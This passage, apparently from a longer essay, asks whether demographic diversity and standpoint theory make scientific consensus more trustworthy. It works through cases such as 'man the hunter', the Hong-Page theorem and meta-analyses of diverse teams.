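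Oreskes's claim is reassuring about consensus, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. American geologists largely rejected continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, while the idea had serious supporters in Britain and South Africa. A reader in Chicago could easily have mistaken the American view for that of scientists everywhere. Doctors did reach a broad consensus that acid caused ulcers, with only a few dissenters. If a few dissenters are enough to rule out a consensus, scientists rarely reach one.

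### The passive egg

Miller's examples of what homogeneous science missed include the human egg. For much of the twentieth century, textbooks described sperm as swimming, competing and penetrating, while the egg drifted and waited. In *The Egg and the Sperm* (1991), the anthropologist Emily Martin collected such passages from books that medical students were using. She argued that these descriptions projected a stereotype of active men and passive women onto two cells.

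Martin compared the textbooks with recent research. Biophysicists at Johns Hopkins University, who hoped to develop a contraceptive, had measured how hard a sperm can push. They found that its forward thrust is very weak and that the sideways motion of its head is about ten times stronger. A sperm would tend to pull away from the egg, but the egg's surface holds it. According to Martin, the researchers continued to describe the sperm as the active partner for more than three years after this result.

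The biologist Paul Gross disputed this history in a 1998 essay, *Bashful Eggs, Macho Sperm, and Tonypandy*, arguing that embryologists knew the egg was active long before feminists took up the subject. He has a point. In the 1910s the American embryologist Frank Lillie proposed that eggs release a substance that makes sperm stick to them, and his former student Ernest Everett Just, one of the few Black biologists of the time, spent much of his career studying what the egg's surface does.

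Both accounts can be largely right, because Martin's best evidence comes from textbooks and Gross's from specialist research. Martin shows that a stereotype shaped how biologists taught and wrote about fertilisation, but there is much less evidence that it stopped them from discovering anything.

Biologists now describe both the egg and the sperm as active. A mammalian sperm must change in the female reproductive tract before it can fertilise an egg. Izumo1, a protein on the sperm's surface, must then bind to Juno, a protein on the egg that researchers in Britain identified in 2014. After one sperm fuses with the egg, the egg changes its surface and coat, which keeps other sperm out. This picture comes mostly from laboratory work by people who were not trying to settle an argument about gender.

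### Man the hunter

In 1966 anthropologists met in Chicago for a symposium called "Man the Hunter". In the book that followed, Sherwood Washburn and C. S. Lancaster argued that hunting had shaped human intelligence, emotions and social life. They reasoned that hunting large animals required tools, planning and cooperation, and that men's activity had driven human evolution because men did the hunting. They described women mainly as mothers who waited for men to bring back meat.

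Sally Slocum replied in the early 1970s with *Woman the Gatherer*. She pointed out that gathering also takes skill and knowledge, and suggested that some of the earliest inventions were containers for food and slings for carrying babies. These would have been made of skin or fibre and rotted away, so archaeologists would find only stone tools. In 1976, Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman developed a fuller account in which mothers who gathered and shared food were central to early human life.

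Longino used this case herself, and it fits her argument closely. A chipped stone could have been a weapon for killing animals or a tool for preparing plants. Someone who assumes that hunting was the important activity will see the stone as evidence of hunting, which then seems to confirm that hunting was important. While nearly everyone made that assumption, the stones appeared to support only one theory.

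Some of the best evidence for the critics came from the same symposium. Richard Lee, one of its organisers, had weighed the food of the !Kung, a foraging people of the Kalahari, and found that plants made up 60 to 80% of it. Women gathered most of those plants. The men in the field had therefore not simply ignored gathering, but Washburn and Lancaster's story of human evolution made little use of Lee's figures.

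Few anthropologists now think that men's hunting alone explains human evolution, but they still disagree about how much women hunted. In 2020 Randall Haas and colleagues described a 9,000-year-old grave in Peru where a young woman was buried with big-game hunting tools. A 2023 survey by Abigail Anderson and colleagues reported that women hunted in 79% of the 63 foraging societies for which they had data. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues then re-examined the survey, found errors in how Anderson's team had selected and coded the societies, and concluded that women sometimes hunt but that men do far more of the hunting in most foraging societies.

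The critics of "man the hunter" were right that a shared assumption had made the theory look better supported than it was, but that does not make all their alternatives correct. Slocum's suggestion about containers is as hard to test as the theory she attacked, because containers made of skin decay.

### Was it background, politics or data?

In both cases, researchers with no feminist purpose had already produced important data. The critics then asked why these findings had not changed the usual story. Longino would expect roughly this, because on her view more data will not help much while everyone interprets them with the same assumption.

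Being a woman was probably not enough to raise that question. Anthropology had famous women, including Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead, decades before anyone wrote *Woman the Gatherer*. The challenge came as the women's movement was growing and more women were entering the field, so it is hard to separate the effect of politics from the effect of numbers. The timing suggests that politics mattered a good deal. If so, the number of women in a field does not reliably show whether its researchers have examined their assumptions about women.

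Historians have also questioned the best-known story of a woman whom science ignored, that of Barbara McClintock. She found that pieces of genetic material in maize can move from one place on a chromosome to another, reported this around 1950, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1983. In her biography *A Feeling for the Organism*, Evelyn Fox Keller writes that McClintock's unusual way of working kept her colleagues from understanding her, and Miller cites Keller for the claim that McClintock's methods came partly from being a woman. But Nathaniel Comfort argues in *The Tangled Field* (2001) that other geneticists accepted fairly soon that the pieces moved. They doubted her larger theory that these movements control how an organism develops, which most biologists still reject. McClintock had also been president of the Genetics Society of America in 1945. If Comfort is right, her case is a poor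 example of a male profession failing to recognize a true idea.

### Didn't science succeed without diversity?

Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the germ theory of disease all came from communities made up almost entirely of European men. Anyone who makes diversity a condition of trustworthy agreement has to explain why these theories were so successful.

Miller replies that diversity comes in degrees, so those communities had some, and also points to errors in the same kind of science. For example, in the 1920s the US government gave newly arrived immigrants intelligence tests that required knowledge of American culture.

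His more interesting argument is that even a true theory may have won only by luck, because a narrow community never thought of a good rival. He draws on the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik, who cares less about whether "man the hunter" was eventually proved wrong than about the fact that anthropologists had not seriously considered anything else.

This is a good argument, but it has more force when a theory rests mostly on assumptions and has faced few tests. Newton's theory correctly describes bridges, tides and satellites. Any rival had to match it on all of these, and Einstein's theory does give nearly the same answers at low speeds and in weak gravity. An all-male profession may have overlooked alternatives, but those alternatives could not have made Newton's predictions fail. A theory of human origins that rests on some chipped stones and a few studies of living foragers is much more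 vulnerable to the assumptions of a narrow community, because many stories fit so little evidence.

The argument is also hard to limit, because every community lacks somebody, and the missing people might always have thought of something better. A critic who wants to lower our confidence in a particular theory should be able to say what kind of alternative those people might have brought, as Slocum did.

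### Physics and mathematics

Miller argues that diversity may matter in physics and mathematics as well as in biology and anthropology, even though objects such as electrons have no gender. He points out that McClintock studied maize rather than people, and that biologists also thought their theories were free of social values until critics showed otherwise. Women are still under-represented in physics and mathematics, so nobody knows what more of them would contribute. Miller puts the burden of proof on those who think diversity matters only in other fields.

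His mathematical example is the "stable marriage" theorem. Some men and an equal number of women each rank the other group. The theorem is that they can always be paired so that no man and woman would both rather have each other than their own partners. One method for finding such a pairing, in which the men propose and each woman keeps the best offer so far, favours the men. For example, if Adam prefers Xenia and Ben prefers Yara, while Xenia prefers Ben and Yara prefers Adam, both men get their first choice and both women their last. If the women propose instead, they get their first choice and the men their last, and the pairing is just as stable.

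Roy Wagner argues that this gendered language kept mathematicians from seeing some of the theorem's implications. Even if he is right, the theorem is still true, and anyone can check the proof. In mathematics, shared assumptions can affect which questions people ask and what they notice about the answers, but they are unlikely to make a false theorem look proved for long.

Shared assumptions can affect physics too, because physicists have to interpret their instruments. The sociologist Harry Collins found that American and Italian physicists drew significantly different conclusions from data on gravitational waves, which Miller cites as a sign that they had different standards of evidence. Sharon Traweek compared particle physicists in Japan and North America and saw parallels between their social organisation and their ideas about the universe, but the *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that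 she avoided drawing bold conclusions about knowledge from this.

These examples support a narrower claim than Miller's. They give some reason to want physicists from different countries and research traditions to agree before trusting a disputed measurement, but very little reason to think that an all-male group would misread a gravitational-wave detector in a way that a mixed group would not. The argument for diversity depends on differences that affect what people would conclude, so anyone who claims that gender is such a difference in physics should have to provide the evidence.

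## Do marginalised groups see things that others miss?

Standpoint theorists think people at the bottom of a social hierarchy are better placed than people at the top to see how it works, but have to do critical work before they see it. This would explain why anthropology had women long before it had critics of the "man the hunter" account of human evolution.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, standpoint theorists make three main claims. The first is that knowledge is socially situated, meaning that people's place in society affects what they notice and can find out. The second is that marginalised groups can more easily become aware of certain things and ask certain questions. The third is that research, particularly on power, should therefore begin with their lives. In Terri Elliot's example of the first claim, one person walks up to a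 building and sees the entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp.

The wheelchair user has a perspective, which people get simply from their social position. A standpoint is a critical understanding of society that people work out from such a position, usually together. A group of wheelchair users might start to develop one by comparing buildings and asking why architects assume that visitors can climb stairs.

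### From Hegel to the school day

In the early nineteenth century the German philosopher Hegel argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx and Engels, and later the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács, made a similar argument about industrial workers. In Marx's view, workers experience directly how an employer profits from their labour, while employers can ignore it.

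In *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Alison Wylie (2012) recounts how feminists adapted this idea in the 1970s and early 1980s. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock pointed out that women worked for wages and also did most of the childcare and housework, which gave them experience of things that men could take for granted. The sociologist Dorothy Smith turned the idea into a research method. With Alison Griffith, she studied how the school day depends on mothers who make lunches, tutor their children and volunteer. A sociologist who began with official categories might not have counted any of this as work.

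The naming of sexual harassment is probably the best example of a standpoint. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's sexual advances, and the state refused her unemployment benefits. She had no accepted term for what had happened to her. When women compared their experiences, many were shocked to find that they were not the only ones it had happened to. Once they had described the pattern and named it, anyone, including men, could investigate it.

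### Harding's argument for strong objectivity

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) argues that starting from marginalised lives makes research more objective. She accepts that repeating an experiment can reveal when one team's values have distorted its results, because teams with different values will probably get different results. But if every team has the same values, they may all make the same mistake, and repeating the experiment will not reveal it. Harding thinks scientists have no procedure even for looking for these shared values, so they discover them only by luck.

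A scientific community also decides who is qualified to criticise it. If it excludes all women and all African Americans, it is unlikely to notice its sexist and racist assumptions, since everyone who remains benefits from them. The usual rules of method cover how to test a hypothesis, but not how to choose a problem or define concepts, and shared assumptions often enter at that stage.

Harding concludes that scientists should examine themselves and their society as critically as they examine whatever they study. She calls this strong objectivity because she thinks the usual ideal of neutrality is too weak a standard. In her view, scientists cannot do this well while they take the dominant group's way of life for granted, so they should start from the lives of people outside that group.

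Starting from someone's life means taking research questions from it. A researcher might notice that many women do a full day's paid work and then the housework, and ask why both jobs fall to them. The answer may lie outside those women's lives, for instance in what employers and policymakers do. Anyone can start from such lives, whatever their own background. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, and that Marx, Engels and Lukács did not do the kind of labour they wrote about. She calls this starting point necessary, but not sufficient, for making research as objective as possible.

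Longino makes much the same argument as Harding about shared assumptions, and on this point both are right. But their argument shows only that a field needs people who do not share its assumptions. These people could be foreigners or members of a rival school, and need not be marginalised. To extend the argument to marginalised lives, Harding needs the further claim that people who benefit from an arrangement are less likely to question it.

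Starting from the lives of marginalised groups is plausibly necessary for exposing mistaken assumptions about women's work. But Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did not start there when they overturned the belief that bacteria cannot live in the stomach, which did not support any social hierarchy. Starting from marginalised lives is therefore not always necessary, though it may be for assumptions that do support a hierarchy.

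### A real advantage, or another argument for diversity?

Wylie treats standpoint theory as a source of questions to investigate in each case: whether a society divides people in ways that affect what they can learn, whether those at the bottom gain any advantage from this, and whether that advantage is relevant to the inquiry. Critics often take the theory to mean that oppressed people automatically know better. Wylie rejects this idea and writes that it is hard to find a standpoint theorist who held it.

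Marginalised people may have evidence that others rarely come across or would prefer to avoid. They may know traditions that developed apart from the dominant culture. They may also have to understand two cultures, which makes them more likely to notice when a practice in one of them is only a custom. In New Zealand, for example, Māori had to learn English to get by under colonial rule, while the colonisers did not have to learn Māori.

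What marginalised groups notice still has to be checked. Kristen Intemann argued in 2010 that standpoint theory is compatible with empiricism, the view that theories must be tested against experience, and Wylie agrees. On this version, a woman's complaint that her department promotes men unfairly is a reason to look at the promotion records, which anyone can read. Intemann also thinks a community benefits from having people in different social positions, not just people with different values and interests. But she thinks it gains little from including an oppressed group unless it reflects critically on what the group's experience reveals.

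Jeong objects that this makes standpoint theory another argument for diversity. To be a separate theory, it has to claim that oppression improves a person's capacity for inquiry. Jeong sets two conditions on this claim. The comparison must hold money, training and professional contacts equal, since oppression usually reduces all three. The improvement must also apply to a meaningful subject, such as poverty or whether longer sentences deter sexual crime, because the claim would be trivial if the subject could be whatever a person happens to be good at investigating.

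Jeong contrasts this strong version with a weak one. In a natural disaster, a researcher who grew up as a low-caste woman in India may understand better than her colleagues why such women have trouble getting public relief, because she can talk to them easily and knows how they live. This does not make her better at development studies as a whole. It helps her with some tasks and not others, as a degree in statistics would. Jeong thinks the weak version belongs within the ordinary case for diversity, as an account of what marginalised people tend to contribute.

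Jeong is right about the logic, but the weak version may be enough for an outsider. Someone who wants to know whether flood relief reaches low-caste women does not have to rank researchers across all of development studies. If researchers agree that it does but have never spoken to these women, their agreement is weak evidence.

### Can other people learn the same things?

The philosopher Lidal Dror argued in 2023 that oppressed people tend to have more experience relevant to understanding oppression and stronger reasons to pay attention to it, but that privileged people could in principle acquire the same knowledge. He makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what an experience is like for the person who has it. On his view, privileged people are often to blame for their ignorance, because they could have done something about it.

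Emily Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, criticises the view that members of dominant groups can never understand some important facts about a marginalised group's oppression. She finds this view implied in some standpoint theorists' work. It follows if only members of the marginalised group can achieve its standpoint and nobody can understand those facts without it. Tilton thinks the view is false and gives members of dominant groups an excuse for not trying to understand.

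Tilton's counterexample comes from the 1970s. In *Against Our Will* (1975), Susan Brownmiller argued that rape is a means of social control and not just random violence. Angela Davis criticised her for relying on the myth that black men are especially likely to rape. Brownmiller was white, and Tilton thinks this helps explain her mistake. But Gerda Lerner, another white woman, had attacked the same myth in 1972 and explained how it harmed black women as well as black men.

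One such case shows that people in Lerner's position can acquire the knowledge, but not how often they do. Tilton accepts that marginalised people have an easier start, because their daily lives give them evidence and a reason to care. Outsiders usually cannot see how much relevant experience each expert has, and the blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) suggests that they can still use social position as a proxy for it.

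Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, argue that emotions can be a source of knowledge, and that some of this knowledge is in principle inaccessible to dominant groups. This may widen Dror's exception, but most of what scientists try to agree on would remain outside it. For example, a man can find out how often women are harassed on their way home, though he may never know how it feels to be a woman who fears it.

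### Which women, and with how much schooling?

Hartsock explained the differences between men and women partly by how they grow up when women do most of the childcare. This made women sound much more alike than they are. Evelyn Fox Keller used a similar theory to connect masculinity with the ideal of the detached scientist, and contrasted that ideal with Barbara McClintock's close identification with her maize plants. In a review of Keller's biography of McClintock, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that he could name many successful male scientists who worked the same way.

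Harding answers that there is no typical woman's life to start from. Rich and poor women, or European and African women, may have conflicting interests, and research should start from many of their lives. This deals with the charge that the theory treats women as uniform, but it makes the theory harder to apply. If starting from different women's lives leads to different conclusions, someone has to decide between them, and can't do so just by pointing out that the women are marginalised.

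Oppression also takes away the means of finding things out. The philosopher Uma Narayan, whom Wylie cites, observes that oppressed people may know how exploitation feels but lack the education to explain how it began or what keeps it going. A farm labourer may know better than any economist how a landlord cheats his workers, without knowing why wages are low across the region. This limits the practical value of Jeong's strong version, because poor students, who might judge poverty better than rich students with the same schooling, usually don't get that schooling.

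### Position or politics?

If a standpoint takes critical work, the people who have done that work should be the ones who challenge a field's assumptions. Archaeology offers a test, because hardly anyone in the field studied gender until the late 1980s. Wylie surveyed participants in a 1989 conference on the subject in Calgary, expecting to find that feminist politics had led them to study gender. Women made up 80% of the presenters, compared with 36% of the members of the Society for American Archaeology. But few participants had a background in feminist scholarship, and more than half of the women said they were not feminists.

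Most of these women had entered the field from the late 1970s onwards, when women's share of it was growing fast. Wylie suggests that working in a male profession led them to question its assumptions about men and women. That is a hypothesis about their motives, and feminists organised the first conferences and wrote the first critiques. Still, the survey suggests that experience can prompt useful questions in people who have not worked out a standpoint. The growing number of women may have mattered more in archaeology than in anthropology.

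Political work also affects how much weight agreement should have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people achieve a standpoint collectively, through political struggle. When women who have never met report the same treatment at work, their reports are independent evidence that it happens. If they then spend years in one movement and come to agree on the cause, that agreement is less independent, because they may all have learned the explanation from the movement. An outsider should therefore give more weight to what people noticed separately than to an explanation they adopted together.

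### When only one side listens

The philosopher Jingyi Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, used computer simulations to test whether a group could gain an advantage simply because others ignore it. Up to 18 simulated people repeatedly choose between two options, such as two drugs. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works more often, say 60% of the time, but the simulated people know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than A.

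Each person starts with a random degree of confidence in B, tries whichever option seems better, and learns from the results. Someone who is 70% confident that B is better becomes 78% confident after seeing it work once. Trying A reveals nothing about B, so if everyone gives up on B, nobody finds out that they were wrong.

In the main version, members of the marginalised group learn from everyone's results, while members of the dominant group learn only from one another's. Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings. As expected, the marginalised group found the better option faster and more often than the dominant group, since it had more information. But except when the problem was very easy, it also found the better option more often than people in a community where everyone learned from everyone.

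This is because a community that shares all its results may abandon B after a short run of bad luck. Members of the dominant group hear about fewer failures, so they are more likely to keep trying B, and the marginalised group can learn from their results. But the community as a whole does worse than one in which everyone listens.

Wu claims only that an advantage could arise in this way. In the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman comments that it is hard to know when a network model applies to a real social system. The advantage in the model also comes from a one-way flow of information, which a group can have without being oppressed. Wu points out that company scientists who read academic papers but keep their own results secret would benefit in the same way. If the dominant group also withholds its results, a small marginalised group may learn less well than the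 dominant one.

### Social questions and technical ones

Standpoint theory matters most for questions where some people regularly encounter facts that the experts do not. If engineers agree that a building is easy to get around in a wheelchair, their agreement is worth much less if no wheelchair user has tried it. But their agreement that a ramp will bear a certain weight is trustworthy even if none of them uses a wheelchair, because they can calculate the answer.

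In the ten-expert example, a 10% chance of a shared bias meant that agreement among all ten favoured a claim by only about 2 to 1. Suppose the bias comes from belonging to the dominant group, and one of the ten is a marginalised person whom it does not affect. If all ten agree, the ratio rises to about 4.4 to 1, even if that person is no better a judge than the others. If they are also better at recognising this kind of mistake, and would endorse a false claim only 10% of the time instead of 40%, the ratio is about 18 to 1. The increase from 2 to 4.4 is the ordinary benefit of diversity, while the increase from 4.4 to 18 depends on the marginalised person having the kind of advantage Jeong describes.

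It matters even more if this person disagrees. In the earlier example, a lone dissenter made a claim more credible because the bias would have made everyone endorse it. Here the bias could still explain why the other nine agree. If the better-placed expert rejects the claim, the ten opinions together roughly halve the odds that it is true, even though nine of the ten support it. These figures assume that the tenth expert has neither this bias nor a comparable one, which an outsider would need some reason to believe.

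The case is weaker on technical questions. Wylie tries to extend it to them with Joan Gero's study of research on Paleoindians, early inhabitants of the Americas. Archaeologists had long described Paleoindians as specialised hunters of mammoth and bison. Men in the field mostly studied hunting weapons and butchery, while women mostly studied simpler stone tools and the wear on their edges. The women found evidence that Paleoindians had gathered and hunted many kinds of food. But other researchers largely overlooked this evidence, and they cited the women less than the men unless the women had published with a male co-author.

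Wylie argues that the same thing could happen in physics. One critic of sexism in the physical sciences remarked that "photons have no gender", but physicists could still overlook important results if they paid less attention to the women who produced them. This is a good reason to ask whose results a consensus leaves out, but it does not suggest that women have special insight into photons. Physicists might equally overlook the work of a man at a little-known university, and in either case they could correct the mistake by reading the neglected papers.

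Harding argues that scientists encounter even electrons only through meanings that their society and earlier scientists have given them. Even if she is right, it is unclear whose life a physicist should start from to ask better questions about electrons.

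## Does demographic variety bring independent judgement?

Outsiders often treat demographic diversity as a proxy for differing assumptions because it is easier to observe, but critics doubt that it is a good proxy.

Their objection concerns the chain of causes needed to justify trusting a consensus more because both men and women accept it. Being a man or a woman must affect what people assume about the question, and those assumptions must affect the mistakes they make. The mistakes must also differ, so that whatever misled the men would not also have misled the women.

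### How weak links multiply

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose gender correlates with some assumption at 0.2, and the assumption correlates with a conclusion at 0.3. If gender affects the conclusion only through that assumption, gender and the conclusion correlate at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

For example, imagine a field that is half women, in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men hold the assumption. Suppose 65% of the people who hold it accept a certain theory, compared with 35% of everyone else. Then 53% of the women and 47% of the men accept the theory. On average, a panel of ten women would contain 5.3 supporters, compared with 4.7 on a panel of ten men.

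These figures are illustrative, and the multiplication fails if something else connects gender with the conclusion, such as women in the field working with different data. Some links between demographic traits and conclusions are also much stronger. A historian's nationality, for instance, may strongly predict which country she blames for a war.

A trait that matters a lot in the wider population may matter little inside a science, because shared training and data can lead different people to the same mistake. Selection has a similar effect. If a graduate programme keeps only students who find its approach convincing, the men and women who stay will think more alike than men and women in general.

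### What averaging can cancel

The social scientist Scott Page has given diversity its best-known mathematical defence. Part of it is an identity about people who estimate a number:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − average of (each guess − average guess)².

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses, which measures how spread out they are.

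| Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 and 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 and 80 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

Suppose the true value is 50. If two people guess 40 and 60, their errors cancel. Guesses of 60 and 80 differ by just as much, but both are too high, so their average is off by 20. If two people both guess 60 and someone who guesses 80 replaces one of them, the pair becomes more diverse and less accurate.

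The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it can't be used to predict whether a newcomer will err in the opposite direction. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it, and accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using it to argue for diversity. If every member of a group is accurate, the average must be accurate too, but varied guesses don't guarantee an accurate average.

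The identity also has little to do with consensus. It gives us a reason to average the views of people who disagree. If ten experts all guess 70 and are off by 20, the variance is zero and their average is also off by 20, whoever they are. When people agree, we need to know how likely they were to make the same mistake.

Suppose each of ten male experts typically misses by 10, in either direction. If their errors are independent, their average typically misses by about 3.2. If their errors correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they all learned from the same data, it misses by about 6.1, and even with a thousand such experts it would miss by 5.5. Replacing five of the ten men with equally accurate women would reduce the typical miss to 4.7 if men's errors were uncorrelated with women's. But if gender is a weak proxy, so that a man's error and a woman's still correlate at 0.28, the miss falls only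 to 6.0.

### The Hong-Page theorem

Page is better known for the slogan "diversity trumps ability", which comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They ran a simulation and then proved a theorem to explain the result.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver is a rule made of three numbers. A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for four steps and eleven steps, and repeats this until none of the three helps. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the team stops when no solver can find a higher value. In one set of 50 trials, teams of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of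 ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar numbers, so they got stuck at the same points.

Romaniega gives a simpler example. A problem has four possible solutions, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Anna can get from the first to the second and from the third to the fourth. Ben can only get from the second to the third. (The names are added here.) Anna is the better solver on average, but two copies of Anna who start at the first solution both get stuck at the second. Anna and Ben together reach the best solution from any starting point. A third solver, Carl, can only get from the first solution to the second. He is as good as Ben on average and also differs from Anna, but he cannot help her because she can already take that step. Romaniega concludes that a group needs someone who can make progress where the others get stuck, which is a more specific requirement than diversity.

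Hong and Page prove that, if the pool of solvers and the teams are large enough, a team drawn at random from the pool will outperform a team of the individually best solvers. The theorem assumes that all solvers value solutions in the same way and never replace a solution with a worse one. It also assumes that one solver is the best on average, and that no solver always finds the best solution. Finally, for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool must be able to improve on it.

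In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticises both parts of the work. She shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it also needs the assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She thinks the corrected version is trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, and we choose a team by rolling a die fifty times. The team will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. If we instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, and fifty copies do no better than one. It is therefore unsurprising that the random team wins, and real employers do not choose among identical copies of people.

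Thompson also reran Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result. But when she picked teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, those teams did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness.

Later work supports the simulation result but not the general claim that diversity beats ability. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, and they reject Thompson's point about randomness because some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. However, when values are completely random, a solver who does best on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers were only lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill could carry over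 from one problem to another, teams of experts typically beat more diverse teams. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not a reliable guide to when it does.

In the model, a team stops when none of its members can find a better solution. Their agreement is more trustworthy if they would have got stuck in different places working alone. But success is guaranteed only under the assumptions that everyone recognises a better solution on sight and that somebody can always improve on a wrong one. Scientists in a dispute often disagree about which theory is better, and if they all share a mistaken assumption, there may be nobody who can improve on the wrong answer.

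The solvers in Hong and Page's model also have no gender or nationality. Hong and Page write that they deal only with differences in how people represent and solve problems, and they warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. Kim reports in *Collective virtue epistemology and the value of identity diversity* that Page thinks identity diversity helps only when it is linked to cognitive diversity. A theorem about abstract solvers cannot show how strong that link is.

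### How mixed teams perform

The largest body of evidence concerns teams at work. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, including some in languages other than English. Their study was a registered report, meaning they fixed their methods before they had results, which left them less room to pick a favourable analysis.

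| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Correlation with performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, type of degree | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Job-related | Length of service, role in the organisation | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |

All three correlations are positive and extremely small. If half of all teams were diverse and half of all teams succeeded, a correlation of 0.014 would mean that 50.7% of the diverse teams succeeded, compared with 49.3% of the others. The correlation was tiny but statistically significant for gender and nationality, and not significant for age or for race or ethnicity.

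Results also differed a lot between settings. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations for demographic diversity lie between about −0.18 and 0.21, so it seems to help some teams and harm others. Correlations were more positive when tasks were complex or needed creativity, but even then they were rarely large. The review *Composition considerations for fluid teams* lists seven earlier meta-analyses of gender diversity, all with effects close to zero. One of them found that mixed teams did better on difficult tasks and worse on simple ones. In *The Diversity Gap*, the case for cognitive diversity is likewise strongest for complex, creative problems, particularly when people are posing questions and thinking up hypotheses.

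This is good evidence against promising companies that a more mixed workforce will perform much better, but it is weaker evidence about science. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, and a company's results depend on much besides how well its managers reason. Only 9% of the demographic results concerned race or ethnicity. The figure for cognitive diversity is also hard to interpret, because most of those studies recorded people's education, which is itself a proxy for how they think. Two economists with the same degree may hold opposite assumptions about markets.

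### Do mixed teams write better papers?

Research on scientists mostly compares the citations of papers by mixed-gender and same-gender teams. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* (Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues, 2013) looked at ecology papers from one American research centre and found that those by mixed teams received 34% more citations. *Gender diversity in research teams and citation impact in Economics and Management* (Maddi and Gingras, 2020) also found an advantage for mixed teams.

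The biggest of these studies, *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022), covers 6.6 million medical papers. Yang and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited of its year. Among teams of more than six authors, 10.2% of mixed-gender teams' papers reached that level, compared with 8.9% of same-gender teams' papers, a relative difference of 14.6%. Mixed teams were also more likely to cite unusual combinations of journals, which Yang and colleagues used as a measure of novelty.

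Mixed-gender teams also had more varied expertise, larger professional networks and more international members. The gender effect shrank but did not disappear when Yang and colleagues allowed for these differences, and it remained when they compared papers by the same researchers. They say that their design does not show cause and effect. People who work well with others may find it easier to assemble a mixed team.

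Yang and colleagues found the largest advantage in evenly split teams. But *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) found that citations in computational language research and library science peaked when one gender made up only 5 to 15% of the team. A mixed team needs at least seven people to fall in that range, since one person in six is already 17%. If women and men contributed different ideas simply because of their gender, it would be odd for the benefit to peak in teams such as nine men and one woman, or the reverse. Team size, or the kind of project that attracts many authors, may explain part of the pattern.

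Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper is right. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019), in *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, point out that mixed teams may attract citations because they are more likely to include a prominent researcher or to know more people. Supervisors' ratings, which are common in business research, may be biased against mixed teams if supervisors hold stereotypes. Steel and colleagues also describe a study of oncofertility, a new field that studies fertility in cancer patients. Teams with more varied knowledge published more, gender diversity made no difference, and international teams published less. These results are roughly what we would expect if demographic traits are a weak proxy.

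### A mixed team is not a mixed field

Whether to trust a consensus depends on the whole field, and none of these studies measures how often mixed fields reach true conclusions. If half of a field's research teams were all women and half were all men, every team would score zero for gender diversity, yet the field would be evenly mixed. If the women's teams and the men's teams separately reached the same result, their agreement might be stronger evidence than agreement among the same people working in mixed teams, because the women and men would have had less chance to pass on one another's mistakes.

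Even if every team in a field is demographically mixed and works well together, they could all inherit the same errors from a shared database.

A direct test would collect past consensus conclusions from many fields, record who had accepted them, and check whether the more demographically diverse groups had been wrong less often. A fair comparison would be hard because science has become more diverse over time, and its recent mistakes have had less time to be discovered. Without such a test, the team studies give only weak, indirect evidence that demographic diversity makes a field's agreement more reliable, and no good reason to think it makes that agreement less reliable.

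### Why not look for different assumptions directly?

Kim imagines a pragmatist who cares only about getting the right answer. If cognitive differences are what help, the pragmatist asks, why not choose people for those differences and ignore their gender and ethnicity? Choosing people by demographic traits requires knowing both which cognitive differences would help and which groups have them.

One reply is that demographic information is often easy to get, whereas how somebody thinks is hard to find out. This is a fair reason for an outsider reading a list of panel members to rely on demographics, but it is less convincing for the person who chose the panel, who could have read the candidates' work.

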